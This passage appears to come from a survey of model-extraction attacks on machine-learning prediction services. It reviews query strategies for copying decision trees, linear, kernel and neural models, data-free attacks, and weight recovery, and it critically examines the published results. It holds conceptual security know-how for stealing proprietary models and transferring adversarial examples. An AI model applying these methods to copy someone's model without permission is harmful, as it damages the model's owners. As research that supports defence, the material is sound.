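The method misses a split when the leaves on either side return the same label and score, because the answer does not change as the input crosses it. Some services, such as BigML, accepted inputs with some features left blank, which helped attackers find these splits. When BigML's tree reached a node that needed a missing feature, it returned that node's value. An attacker can therefore begin with an empty input, which stops at the root, and fill in one feature at a time. Only the feature on which the root splits will change the answer. After finding that split, the attacker works down the tree layer by layer.

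Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on eight trees from BigML's public gallery, which the firm's own users had trained. Three of the results show how much depends on whether the leaves are distinguishable:

| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct leaf answers | Agreement on real records, complete inputs | Agreement on real records, blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 100% (101,057 queries) | 100% (29,609 queries) |
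| Preferred way of cooking steak | 193 | 28 | 92.45% (3,652 queries) | 100% (4,013 queries) |
| Whether an email is spam | 219 | 78 | 87.20% (42,324 queries) | 99.70% (21,808 queries) |

The spam tree also shows that poorly chosen test inputs can make a copy look more accurate than it is. The copy made from complete inputs matched the target on every random input but on only 87.2 per cent of real emails. Random inputs probably fell mostly into a few large regions, while real emails also reached the small regions that the attack had missed.

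Path finding needs many queries. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, rates it the least efficient of the attacks it compares, at 66 to 317 queries per parameter. Tramèr and colleagues used the same range of queries per leaf on the gallery trees they copied perfectly from complete inputs. Khouna and colleagues point out that the attack also does not work on random forests, because a forest's answer does not identify a leaf in any of its trees.

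The attack does much worse when a service returns only its prediction. Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026), in *TrEEStealer*, trained ten trees on BigML with the default settings and gave the path-finding attacker only their predictions. On the eight trees that classified inputs, the best copies agreed with their targets on 54 to 95 per cent of records. The worst result came from a diabetes tree with 126 leaves and two possible labels, and was close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The other two were regression trees, which predict a number and so tend to give each leaf its own answer. The attack copied one of them perfectly with 28,088 queries, but on the other, which had 235 leaves, it ran past the one-hour limit and produced almost nothing usable. The attack improved considerably when the service also returned confidence scores.

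### Taking the scores away

Suppose the service in the worked example returns only "yes" when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero and "no" otherwise, instead of scores. The attacker can still find the boundary by line search, moving an input along a straight line until the label changes. The input (0, 0) gives "yes" and (0, 1) gives "no", so the boundary crosses the line between them. Repeatedly halving the segment that contains the crossing locates it at (0, 0.5), to within 0.001, after ten rounds.

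The attacker then raises x₁ by 1. The new input, (1, 0.5), gives "yes", so the attacker searches along x₂ and finds that the label changes to "no" at (1, 2.5). Raising x₁ by one unit therefore has the same effect as lowering x₂ by two, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The procedure takes about 26 queries, compared with three when the service returned scores, and each additional feature adds another search. Labels also give less information than scores, because they can't distinguish this model from one with weights (4, −2) and a constant of 1, which has the same boundary but returns more extreme probabilities.

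Tramèr and colleagues tested Lowd and Meek's 2005 attack on two-class linear models and found that it needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as equation solving. They compared it with adaptive retraining, in which the attacker divides the query budget into several rounds. The first round uses random inputs, and later rounds use inputs near the decision boundary of the attacker's copy of the model. Shi and colleagues later used much the same method on tweets.

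Adaptive retraining used an average of 827 queries to produce copies that matched the target on more than 99 per cent of tested inputs. It beat training on the same number of random inputs, and when queries were few it also beat Lowd and Meek's method. Once there were enough queries to run a line search for every feature, Lowd and Meek's method was clearly better, because it calculates the boundary directly instead of learning it from examples.

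Adaptive retraining has a practical advantage over line search when the service processes raw inputs itself. Many services convert a category such as colour into yes-or-no features, one for each possible value. A raw input can only set each feature to yes or no, so an attacker cannot move gradually along it, and line search fails. Tramèr and colleagues found that adaptive retraining worked about as well under this restriction as without it.

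Models with several labels are harder to copy from labels alone. Lowd and Meek's method does not apply to them, and a version that trained a copy on points found by line search did no better than random queries, possibly because it had to divide its searches among several boundaries. Adaptive retraining did best. Tramèr and colleagues used 100 queries per parameter to get above 99.9 per cent agreement with the original model, which came to 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for a model that recognised handwritten digits. Equation solving gave similar or better copies with a hundredth of the queries. That difference might deter an attacker who pays per query, but someone trying to evade an intrusion detector might still find the attack worthwhile.

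Attackers who only want to evade a classifier may not need a full copy of it. Lowd and Meek studied how hard it is to find an input that a classifier lets through and that is nearly as close as possible to the attacker's preferred input, such as a spam message with as few changed words as possible. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) gives algorithms that find such inputs without reconstructing the boundary, even for a family of classifiers that attackers generally cannot reconstruct efficiently. Some spammers therefore need fewer queries than extraction would take.

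### Inventing better queries for linear models

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a newer query-synthesis method on linear classifiers that return only labels. At each step, the method creates an input that will rule out many of the halfspaces that still fit the answers. On the handwritten-digit data, which has 64 features, the attack needed 900 queries to reduce the geometric error to 10⁻⁴, meaning that the copy's weight vector points within about six thousandths of a degree of the original's. On all their data sets, the computation took under two minutes, and the number of queries rose only linearly as the error shrank exponentially, as theory predicts.

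For comparison, Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran Lowd and Meek's line searches on the same data. That attack used 1,879 queries on the digits and ended with a geometric error of 0.665, or an angle of about 39 degrees between the copy's weight vector and the original's. Tramèr and colleagues had obtained results that look far better, but they allowed 50 queries per parameter, which would be 3,250 for a model of this size, and judged copies by how often they agreed with the target. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that Lowd and Meek did not design their method to minimise geometric error. The newer method is probably better on linear models, but how much better depends on the test.

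### Kernel classifiers

A support vector machine places its boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. Its kernel version labels an input by adding up weighted similarities between the input and some of the training examples, which lets the boundary curve. These models return no probabilities, so an attacker can't recover them by solving equations. With some similarity measures, the attacker can rewrite the model as a linear one with more features and then run line searches. The most common measure, the radial basis function, would require infinitely many features.

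Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive retraining. They tried a range of values for the setting that controls how quickly similarity fades with distance, and kept the value whose copy best matched the target. With an average of 2,050 queries, their copies agreed with the targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs.

Extended adaptive training, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' version, chooses queries one at a time. It starts with a copy trained on random inputs. In each round, the attacker generates a batch of random candidates, runs them through the copy, and sends the service only the one closest to the copy's decision boundary. The attacker then updates the copy with the answer before the next round.

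Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the saving over the older attack at between 5 and 224 times:

| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Score | Extended adaptive training: queries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (census) | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

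They label the scores "accuracy", but the scores probably measure how often the copy and the target agree. A decision tree they trained on the census data got only 81.2 per cent of the true labels right, so 98.2 per cent accuracy on the true labels would be remarkable for a support vector machine.

The attack that used fewer queries also produced a worse copy on three of the four data sets. The error rate rose from 1.5 to 5.5 per cent on the mushrooms and from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent on the breast cancer data. The last few points of agreement tend to take the most queries, so the older attack might have reached 94.5 per cent agreement on the mushrooms long before its 11,301st query. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same number of queries or stop them at the same level of agreement, but the published figures come from neither kind of test.

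The census data are the exception, since the newer attack used fewer queries there and also performed better. But 48 answers are very few for a model with more than a hundred features. The target may have been nearly trivial, for instance because it gave almost everyone the same label. If so, the more than 200-fold reduction in queries would be weak evidence about harder targets.

The source of the savings is also unclear. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attribute them to a better measure of uncertainty and to avoiding the queries that a line search uses. But Tramèr and colleagues write that their attack also looked for uncertain points on the copy, which takes no queries. Part of the difference may come from retraining after every answer instead of only after each large batch.

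### Trees without scores

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used importance-weighted active learning to attack decision trees that return only labels. The attacker goes through a stream of random inputs and decides whether to query each one by comparing the tree that best fits the answers so far with the best-fitting tree that would give the new input a different label. If the two fit almost equally well, the input's label is still uncertain, so the attacker sends it. If the second tree fits much worse, the attacker sends the input only with some lower probability.

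Skipping the easy inputs would normally bias the sample towards hard ones. To correct for this, the method counts each queried input 1/p times when it measures a tree's error, where p is the probability that the input was sent. An input with a one-in-ten chance of being sent counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar inputs that the attacker probably skipped.

The table below compares the attack with path finding, which had the benefit of knowing which leaf each input reached:

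| Data set | Target's accuracy | Path finding: queries | Labels only: queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| Steak survey | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |
| Iris (flowers) | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| Happiness survey | 79% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |

Without leaf identifiers, the attacker needed up to about 14 times as many queries, though on the steak data the label-only attack needed fewer than path finding. Hiding the identifiers therefore seems to give a provider only moderate protection. But the table reports accuracy rather than fidelity, so it is weak evidence of how closely the attacker copied the target.

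The problem is clearest in the steak data. The copy was right about 73.1 per cent of the time and the target 52.1 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21 per cent of the test records, and the copy's fidelity was at most 79 per cent. It is also hard to see how a copy that learned only from the target's answers could predict how people like their steak so much better than the target did. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the results as comparable and do not discuss this gap.

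Similar accuracies do not establish high fidelity. On the census data, the two models scored 80.2 and 81.2 per cent, so their fidelity could be anywhere from about 61 per cent, if they made their mistakes on different people, to 99 per cent, if they made nearly all the same ones.

The two largest query counts are also suspiciously close to five times the size of their datasets. The census data contain 48,842 records, and one version of the happiness survey contains 51,020. The researchers may have set the length of the stream at five times the size of the data. If so, the attack queried nearly every input it saw, and its rule for skipping inputs saved almost no queries.

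### Combining the methods

More recent studies combine these methods and test which parts help. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers six tabular data sets and five types of simple classifier. It starts with Autolycus, an earlier attack on services that explain their decisions, which uses each explanation to choose the next query. One popular explanation tool, LIME, lists the features that most influenced a decision and the range each value fell in, for example an income between £20,000 and £30,000.

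Magara and colleagues found that knowing which features mattered most gave the attacker no consistent advantage over picking features at random. Using the endpoints of the feature ranges in LIME's explanations raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points on data with continuous features. By default, LIME places these endpoints at the quartiles of a background data set, so they don't depend on the target model. An attacker with a few similar records can calculate roughly the same values without requesting an explanation.

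Their own attack combines such ranges, which the attacker constructs, with two older ideas. It spreads its queries widely over the input space so that it does not miss whole regions, and it bisects the line between pairs of inputs with opposite labels, as in a line search. On targets with continuous features, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than that of Autolycus when the service withheld the ranges, and 7.0 points higher than that of Autolycus with them. In these tests, placing queries well helped more than having the explanations.

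### What stand-in models can show

Researchers trained most of these targets on small public data sets. The iris data cover 150 flowers with four features each, the diabetes data cover 768 patients with eight, and several other sets consist of artificial points with only two features. Using such small data sets hardly matters for equation solving, because the count of d + 1 queries comes from algebra. Extracting a lender's logistic regression with 500 features would take 501 queries if the service returned exact scores, however the lender trained the model.

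The number of queries that adaptive retraining needs is harder to generalize. It depends on the shape of the decision boundary and on how many realistic inputs lie close to it, and a researcher cannot work out either from a model with eight features. *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review, objected that Tramèr and colleagues had not tested very large feature spaces or very large networks, which might require orders of magnitude more queries. The review also argued that providers could easily spot random queries, even if an attacker spread them over many accounts.

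Small data sets also lead to small test sets. The two iris scores in the tree experiment, 86.8 and 89.4 per cent, are about what 33 and 34 correct answers out of 38 would give, so the copy's apparent lead over its target may be a difference of one correct answer.

Laboratory attackers usually know what type of model they are attacking, which helps them considerably. Tramèr and colleagues copied the 530-parameter census model perfectly with 530 queries when they used the right type. When they used a neural network instead, they reached 99.5 per cent agreement with ten times as many queries. Khouna and colleagues found that copies of trees and forests were better when the attacker trained a model of the same type, although knowing the target's exact training settings gave no further benefit. A real attacker who does not know the type can try several on the same set of answers and keep the one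 that best predicts answers held back for testing. This takes more computing time but few extra queries.

Many experiments also give the attacker some realistic inputs. Magara and colleagues took theirs from the same data set as the target's training records, but did not use the training records themselves. They also assumed that the service returned probabilities and that the copy was the same type of model as the target, and they do not claim that their results hold without these conditions. An outsider attacking a hospital's model may have no comparable patient records, and would have to use invented inputs or public data less similar to the hospital's.

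## Laboratory attacks on deep neural networks

A neural network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total and sends the result to the next layer. A deep network has many layers, and its decision boundary can take far more complex shapes than a linear model's.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested attacks on small neural networks with one hidden layer and about 1,080 parameters on average. They expected networks to be harder to copy than linear models when the service returned only labels. In that setting, with 108,200 queries per model, or 100 for each parameter, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16 per cent of held-out records. Adaptive retraining, which had clearly beaten random queries on linear models, gave little benefit over them at any budget tested. Access to scores helped far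 more, and 5,410 random queries on average were then enough for more than 99.9 per cent agreement.

The shape of the boundary probably explains the difference from linear models. A few points determine a flat boundary, but a point on a bent boundary gives little information about distant parts. The attacker therefore needs many points spread over the whole boundary, which a large random sample already provides.

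### Choosing queries from a pool

Later attacks went after larger networks, mostly image classifiers, and replaced random inputs with real images or texts. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, tested the pool-based loop in a systematic way. Their attacker has a pool of public, unlabelled data and a fixed query budget, here 10,000:

1. The attacker sets aside 2,000 queries for checking the copy's progress, picks 1,000 items from the pool at random and sends them to the service.
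2. The attacker trains a copy on the answers.
3. The attacker runs the copy on every remaining item in the pool, which uses no queries.
4. A selection rule uses the copy's outputs to pick the next batch, about 700 items if the remaining budget is split over ten rounds.
5. The attacker sends the batch to the service, adds the answers to the training data and retrains the copy from scratch. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat until the budget runs out.

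The simplest selection rule picks the items on which the copy is most uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its label probabilities, −Σ p ln p. Probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 have an entropy of about 1.10, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, so the attacker would send the first item. Another rule, DFAL, calculates how small a change to each image would flip the copy's label, and picks the images that need the smallest change because they are close to the copy's decision boundary. The attacker sends the original images, not the altered ones.

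Both rules can fill a batch with near-duplicates. If the copy confuses two kinds of traffic sign, the 700 most uncertain images may all show those two signs, even though labels for the first 50 would have resolved most of the confusion. The K-center rule selects for variety instead. It compares the copy's scores for each unlabelled item with its scores for the labelled ones, and picks the item farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour. It then treats that item as labelled and repeats the process. Pal and colleagues also used DFAL to draw up a shortlist and K-center to choose from it.

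They attacked three image classifiers, which recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The pool was 120,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They also attacked three text classifiers, two for film reviews (MR and IMDB) and one for news topics (AG News), using 89,000 passages from Wikipedia. The services returned only labels. The table gives the copies' fidelity, measured on test data like the target's own:

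| Target | Random, 20,000 queries | K-center, 20,000 queries | Random, 30,000 queries | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.90% | 96.47% | 97.36% | 98.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.38% | 72.97% | 76.82% | 84.99% |
| GTSRB | 79.49% | 83.59% | 83.84% | 93.68% |
| MR | 79.46% | 81.96% | 82.36% | 86.21% |
| IMDB | 74.70% | 80.24% | 79.23% | 86.38% |
| AG News | 82.76% | 84.21% | 84.20% | 90.07% |

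On four of the six targets, K-center with 20,000 queries did about as well as random choice with 30,000, a saving of roughly a third. It saved less on the other two. Across all five budgets, from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, K-center beat random choice in 28 of 30 comparisons, by an average of two percentage points. Picking the best rule for each comparison after seeing the results raises the average gain to 2.5 points (range 0.2 to 7.1), but a real attacker can't do that.

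The largest gain, seven points, is also doubtful. It comes from IMDB at 20,000 queries, where the random learner scored four points lower than it had with 15,000. More data should not make a copy worse, so the low score was probably due to chance, as was part of the gain.

Getting scores helped the attacker much more than choosing the queries. With 10,000 queries, scores raised fidelity from 64.20 to 77.29 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71 to 86.90 per cent on GTSRB. The kind of input mattered even more. Pal and colleagues trained copies on the target's answers to 100,000 images of random noise, and the CIFAR-10 copy agreed with its target 10.62 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten labels. The target rarely used some of its labels on noise, so the copy could not learn them.

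### Why choosing helps less here

Active learning cut the number of queries by at most a third in these experiments, although in theory it can cut them exponentially. One reason is that the copy's uncertainty poorly predicts which answers would be informative. Neural networks often give high scores to wrong labels, especially after training on little data, so the copy can be confidently wrong about items that the uncertainty rule then skips. In Pal and colleagues' tests, this rule did worse than random choice in 7 of 30 comparisons. The rule can also select irrelevant items from the pool. A copy of a traffic-sign classifier may be very unsure about a photograph of a dog, but learning which sign the target assigns to the dog does little to help the copy distinguish a speed limit of 50 from one of 80.

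The attacker also has to choose queries in batches, because retraining a deep network after every answer would take too long. Smaller batches might help, since the attacker would choose each one using a more recent copy. When Pal and colleagues doubled the number of rounds from 10 to 20 with the same 10,000 queries, fidelity rose by 0.94 points on MNIST but by less than 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

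Another reason is that attackers rarely start from nothing. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes attackers who begin with a public network already trained on a large image collection and adapt it to the target's answers. Such a network can already detect edges, textures and objects, so it mainly has to learn how the target maps them to labels, and almost any varied set of images will teach it that. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the well-known attack Knockoff Nets performed well with mismatched architectures only when both target and copy used pretrained networks.

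Attackers can also learn from images they never send to the target. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a training method that guesses labels for unlabelled images and trains on those guesses along with the target's answers. With 250 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, their copy reached 87.98 per cent accuracy, while ordinary training needed 4,000 queries to reach 86.51 per cent. This 16-fold saving did not require choosing queries cleverly, but it relied on the generous assumption that the attacker had all of the target's training images and lacked only their labels. They suggest adding active learning but did not test the combination, and active learning may add less once the copy has learned so much from unlabelled data.

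### Where the queries come from

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its labels mean. The attacker queries the target with images from an unrelated public collection and trains a copy on the probabilities it returns. This training step is a form of distillation, which some AI companies now accuse rivals of using on their language models.

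Orekondy and colleagues compared two ways of picking the images. Random selection produced copies that performed well, even when the copy's architecture differed from the target's. The other method used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries options, here categories of image, and comes to favour those that earn high rewards. One possible reward was the gap between the copy's answer and the target's, since a large gap means the copy still has something to learn. This learned policy needed fewer queries only in some settings. Pal and colleagues point out that it also relies on a collection that people have already sorted into categories, whereas K-center needs no labels. Researchers still use both methods as standard attacks, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs Knockoff Nets with adaptive sampling alongside plain querying.

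Published attacks differ in both their data and their selection rule, so a better result could come from either. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison to separate the two effects. They gave attackers varying shares of the target's own training data, from none to half, and filled the rest of the query budget from other sources, such as random noise, related public images or synthetic images. The attackers saw the full set of probabilities.

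On CIFAR-10, where the target's accuracy was 95.54 per cent, an attacker who queried a random tenth of the training images built a copy with 79.21 per cent accuracy. With half of the images, the copy reached 92.09 per cent. Extra queries from other sources raised performance by up to 50 per cent for attackers with a hundredth of the training images, but by at most 1.4 per cent for those with half. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to data like the target's matters more than how the attacker picks queries.

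The experiment supports this conclusion better for data sources than for selection rules, because it did not compare rules such as K-center with random choice within a single pool, as Pal and colleagues did. The two studies are consistent, though. Choosing well from an ImageNet pool gained about two points, while moving from a tenth to half of the real training images gained nearly 13. Tests on live services have also found that active learning adds little.

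Shafran and colleagues also trained copies on the true labels of the same images, without querying the target. These did about as well as copies trained on the target's labels or full probabilities. An attacker with suitable data therefore gains little from the target beyond having the images labelled. Pal and colleagues did find that probabilities were worth 13 points on CIFAR-10, but their attacker used unrelated images. Shafran and colleagues likewise found that probabilities helped when the queries looked very different from the training data.

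Training on a target's outputs can also produce a more accurate copy than training on public labels. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion images, which picked the right one of 1,000 labels 84.2 per cent of the time. They queried it with a tenth of the ImageNet training set, about 130,000 images, and built a copy with 64.5 per cent accuracy. The same training method with ImageNet's own labels gave 62.5 per cent. Querying the target therefore added two percentage points, but the copy was still almost 20 points less accurate than the target.

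### Attacks without real data

In 2021, Jean-Baptiste Truong and colleagues proposed data-free model extraction (DFME) for attackers who have no suitable images. The attacker trains a generator and a copy of the target model together. The generator learns to turn random numbers into images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy learns to agree with the target on those images. Ideally, each round finds and repairs a weakness in the copy. DFME is a form of query synthesis because the generator creates the queries.

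Training the generator takes many queries. To improve an image, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer would change if each pixel changed. A prediction service doesn't provide this information, so the attacker has to estimate it by sending slightly altered versions of the image and comparing the answers. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this kind of attack needs millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. Shafran and colleagues gave DFME 20 million queries in their tests on CIFAR-10, a data set of 60,000 images.

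Many of the early queries are wasted because an untrained generator produces noise, and the target's outputs on noise reveal little about how it classifies real images. This is known as the cold-start problem. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a one in ten million chance of falling in the region where a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs are useful.

*INVERSENET* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts with real public images and then tries to reconstruct the target's training data. The attacker chooses a varied set of public images with a K-center rule, queries the target with them and trains a first copy. The attacker then picks the images farthest from the copy's decision boundary, whereas an uncertainty rule would pick the nearest. Gong and colleagues argue that these typical examples are better for model inversion. The attacker queries them and trains an inversion network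 that takes the target's answer and produces a matching image. Given "stop sign" as input, the network returns an average-looking stop sign. The attacker alters such images, for example by cropping or rotating them, sends them to the service and retrains the copy on the answers.

With 10,000 queries that returned only labels, the copies agreed with their targets on 93.2 per cent of MNIST, 86.1 per cent of GTSRB and 75.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images. Gong and colleagues report that their attack beat ActiveThief, Knockoff Nets and an earlier synthetic attack at every query budget they tried. The reconstructed images seem to have contributed little to this agreement, most of which came from the public images chosen earlier. The reconstructed images used only a tenth of the query budget, increasing their number from 1,000 to 4,000 made almost no difference, and removing them lowered agreement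 by about two percentage points.

Two of the published results are also hard to reconcile. The test of the separate stages reached 75.59 per cent agreement on GTSRB with 9,000 queries, whereas the main experiment reached 86.1 per cent with 10,000 queries split in nearly the same way. The extra 1,000 queries are unlikely to explain a gain of more than ten points.

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, attacked the cold start directly. They replaced the untrained generator with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that already produces realistic pictures. The attacker searches among the generator's internal codes, each of which corresponds to an image, for pictures on which the target's probabilities are most evenly spread. When the search finds one, the attacker also queries a cluster of similar pictures, so that the copy learns how the boundary runs nearby. The table shows how often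 the copies agreed with their targets when the service returned only labels:

| Data set | Knockoff Nets, 2,000 queries | DFME, 2,000 queries | DiMEx, 2,000 queries | Knockoff Nets, 100,000 queries | DFME, 100,000 queries | DiMEx, 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.2% | 35.6% | 52.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 25.1% | 41.5% | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
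| GTSRB | 42.1% | 38.2% | 55.4% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 41.5% | 12.4% | 45.2% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

DiMEx had a clear early lead and was still ahead on all five data sets at 10,000 queries, but by 100,000 it led only on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. Realistic images therefore mainly save the attacker from wasting queries at the start. The early copies were still poor, since a copy that agrees with its target 52 per cent of the time would be of little use to anyone trying to avoid fees.

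The results leave some doubt about how much the search contributes. The search looks for pictures with evenly spread probabilities, but a service that returns only a label gives it no probabilities to compare. In the label-only tests, the advantage may therefore come mostly from the generator's realistic pictures. DFME's results are also surprisingly strong for 100,000 queries, given how many it has needed elsewhere. The attack is data-free only in the sense that the attacker collects no images, since Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of them.

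Thesia and Suthar cite a 2025 study by Ankita Raj and colleagues that found that classifiers adapted from large pretrained vision models are much easier to steal than older convolutional networks. Both the owner and the attacker can use the public model's features. As more companies build on such models, attackers may need less data of their own.

### Accuracy is easier to copy than mistakes

A copy can become accurate by learning from many sources, including pretrained networks and unlabelled images. Its fidelity also depends on repeating the target's mistakes, many of which arise by chance during training. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, so two networks trained on the same data make mistakes on different inputs.

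Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their attacker had the target's training images and knew exactly how its owner had trained it. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.4 per cent of test images. Using the same starting weights and the same order of examples raised this to just 93.7 per cent, because even the graphics chips' arithmetic varies slightly between runs. The target itself was right about 90 per cent of the time. Away from realistic images, agreement was much lower:

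| Test inputs | Agreement, different randomness | Agreement, same randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that no attacker who learns from the target's answers could exceed about 93.4 per cent agreement with the target in this setting, but that is too strong as a general limit. In another experiment on the same data set, they raised agreement from 95 to 96.5 per cent by also matching how the target's output changes with each pixel, although this requires more access than most services give. On SVHN, their MixMatch copies agreed with the target on 97.61 per cent of test images after 4,000 queries. The ceiling seems to depend on how hard the task is, since two classifiers that are nearly always right will mostly agree.

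Some attackers need much less agreement between their copy and the target model. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues wanted to find adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. They built a copy of the target, found changes that fooled the copy, and sent the altered images to the target. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Papernot's team aimed for only about 80 per cent agreement and found this was enough for adversarial examples to also fool the target with high probability.

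The attacker queries the target with a few images like those in its training set and trains a rough copy on the answers. The attacker then changes each image slightly in the direction that most affects the copy's answer, sends the new images to the target and retrains the copy. These queries cluster near the copy's decision boundary, where the attacker needs the copy to be accurate. The resulting copies are poor substitutes for the target in ordinary use, and *D-ADD* (2025) notes that they are much less accurate than copies from attacks aimed at general performance.

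A rough copy of a model can be enough to fool the original because the attacker chooses which inputs to alter and by how much. The copy's decision boundary may be slightly misplaced, but a larger change can move an image across both models' boundaries. Models trained for the same task also tend to rely on similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another.

Pal and colleagues tested how well altered images carried over from their own copies, using the same type of change for all of them:

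| Target | Papernot's method | ActiveThief, random choice | ActiveThief, K-center | ActiveThief, DFAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40.28% | 49.77% | 47.75% | 59.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.61% | 85.76% | 85.26% | 84.25% |
| GTSRB | 84.83% | 93.41% | 93.45% | 93.83% |

The figures are the share of altered images that the target got wrong. Choosing the queries helped on MNIST when the attacker used DFAL, but random choice did best on CIFAR-10. These rates may overstate how well all the attacks worked, because large changes can confuse a classifier even when the attacker computes them from a poor copy of it. Pal and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 per pixel, probably a quarter of the full brightness range, whereas Jagielski and colleagues used 0.03 for CIFAR-10, which they describe as the most common setting.

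### Recovering the weights themselves

Attackers who need perfect fidelity can try to calculate the network's weights instead of training a copy. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made up of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches on or off, and each crease reveals something about one unit's weights.

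A network with two inputs and one hidden unit outputs 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁ to find the crease, the point where the slope changes. At x₁ = 0, the output and slope are both 0. At x₁ = 2, the output is 9 and the slope is 6. The straight lines through these two points meet at x₁ = 0.5. The attacker queries that point, gets 0 as predicted, and concludes that the interval contains a single crease. A different output would have meant more creases, and the attacker would have split the interval. Each slope takes two nearby queries to estimate, so this method finds the crease in a handful of queries, while a precise binary search would need dozens.

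The attacker then measures how much the slope changes at the crease in each direction. It changes by 6 along x₁ and by 3 along x₂, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Moving both inputs up together changes the slope by 3. If the weights had the same sign, the change would have been 9, so they must have opposite signs, in the ratio 2 to −1. Their absolute size doesn't matter for a functionally equivalent copy.

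The attacker then uses more queries to find which side of the crease the unit is active on. After repeating this for every hidden unit, the attacker knows the first layer and can find the last by solving a system of linear equations.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained to recognise MNIST digits. For networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, the copies matched the target on all 10,000 test images, using about 150,000 to 600,000 queries, or roughly 12 per parameter. A network with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and its copy disagreed with the target on two test images because of small errors in a few weights. Jagielski and colleagues extended the attack to 400,000 parameters, with 99.31 per cent agreement, by fixing the recovered first layer and training the remaining values on the target's outputs. Every adversarial example they made with the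 recovered networks also fooled the originals.

The attack needs very precise outputs. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the service returned the network's raw values, before it converted them to probabilities, as 64-bit numbers. The network also had to have more inputs than hidden units. Some networks would resist any attack of this kind. They prove that a network with 3k hidden units can be zero everywhere except on a tiny region of the input space. An attacker might need p^k queries to find that region, where p is the number of values each input can take. For 30 hidden units and 8-bit images, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴ queries. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such networks.

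Deeper networks are harder to extract in practice. A crease may come from a unit in any layer, and the attacker has to work out which. The attacker also cannot directly set the inputs to later layers, and errors in the recovered first-layer weights grow as the calculation moves through the network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov addressed these problems by treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher. They adapted differential cryptanalysis, which recovers a key by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. Their method worked on networks with more than one hidden layer.

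This approach can still work when the network returns only labels. The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, which meet where a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker can find points on the boundary by binary search, trace the flat pieces and use the angles between them to work out the weights. In 2025, Carlini, Adi Shamir and colleagues published a label-only attack whose number of queries and running time grow polynomially with the size of the network, and tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers and nearly a million parameters. Unlike the pool-based attacks, these methods depend entirely on choosing each query based on earlier answers. They were designed for fully connected ReLU networks, whereas most large image classifiers use convolutions or attention.

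## Experiments that recover information about training data

Extracting a model sometimes also gives the attacker part of its training data. More often, the attacker cannot see the data directly and has to infer something about them from the model's outputs.

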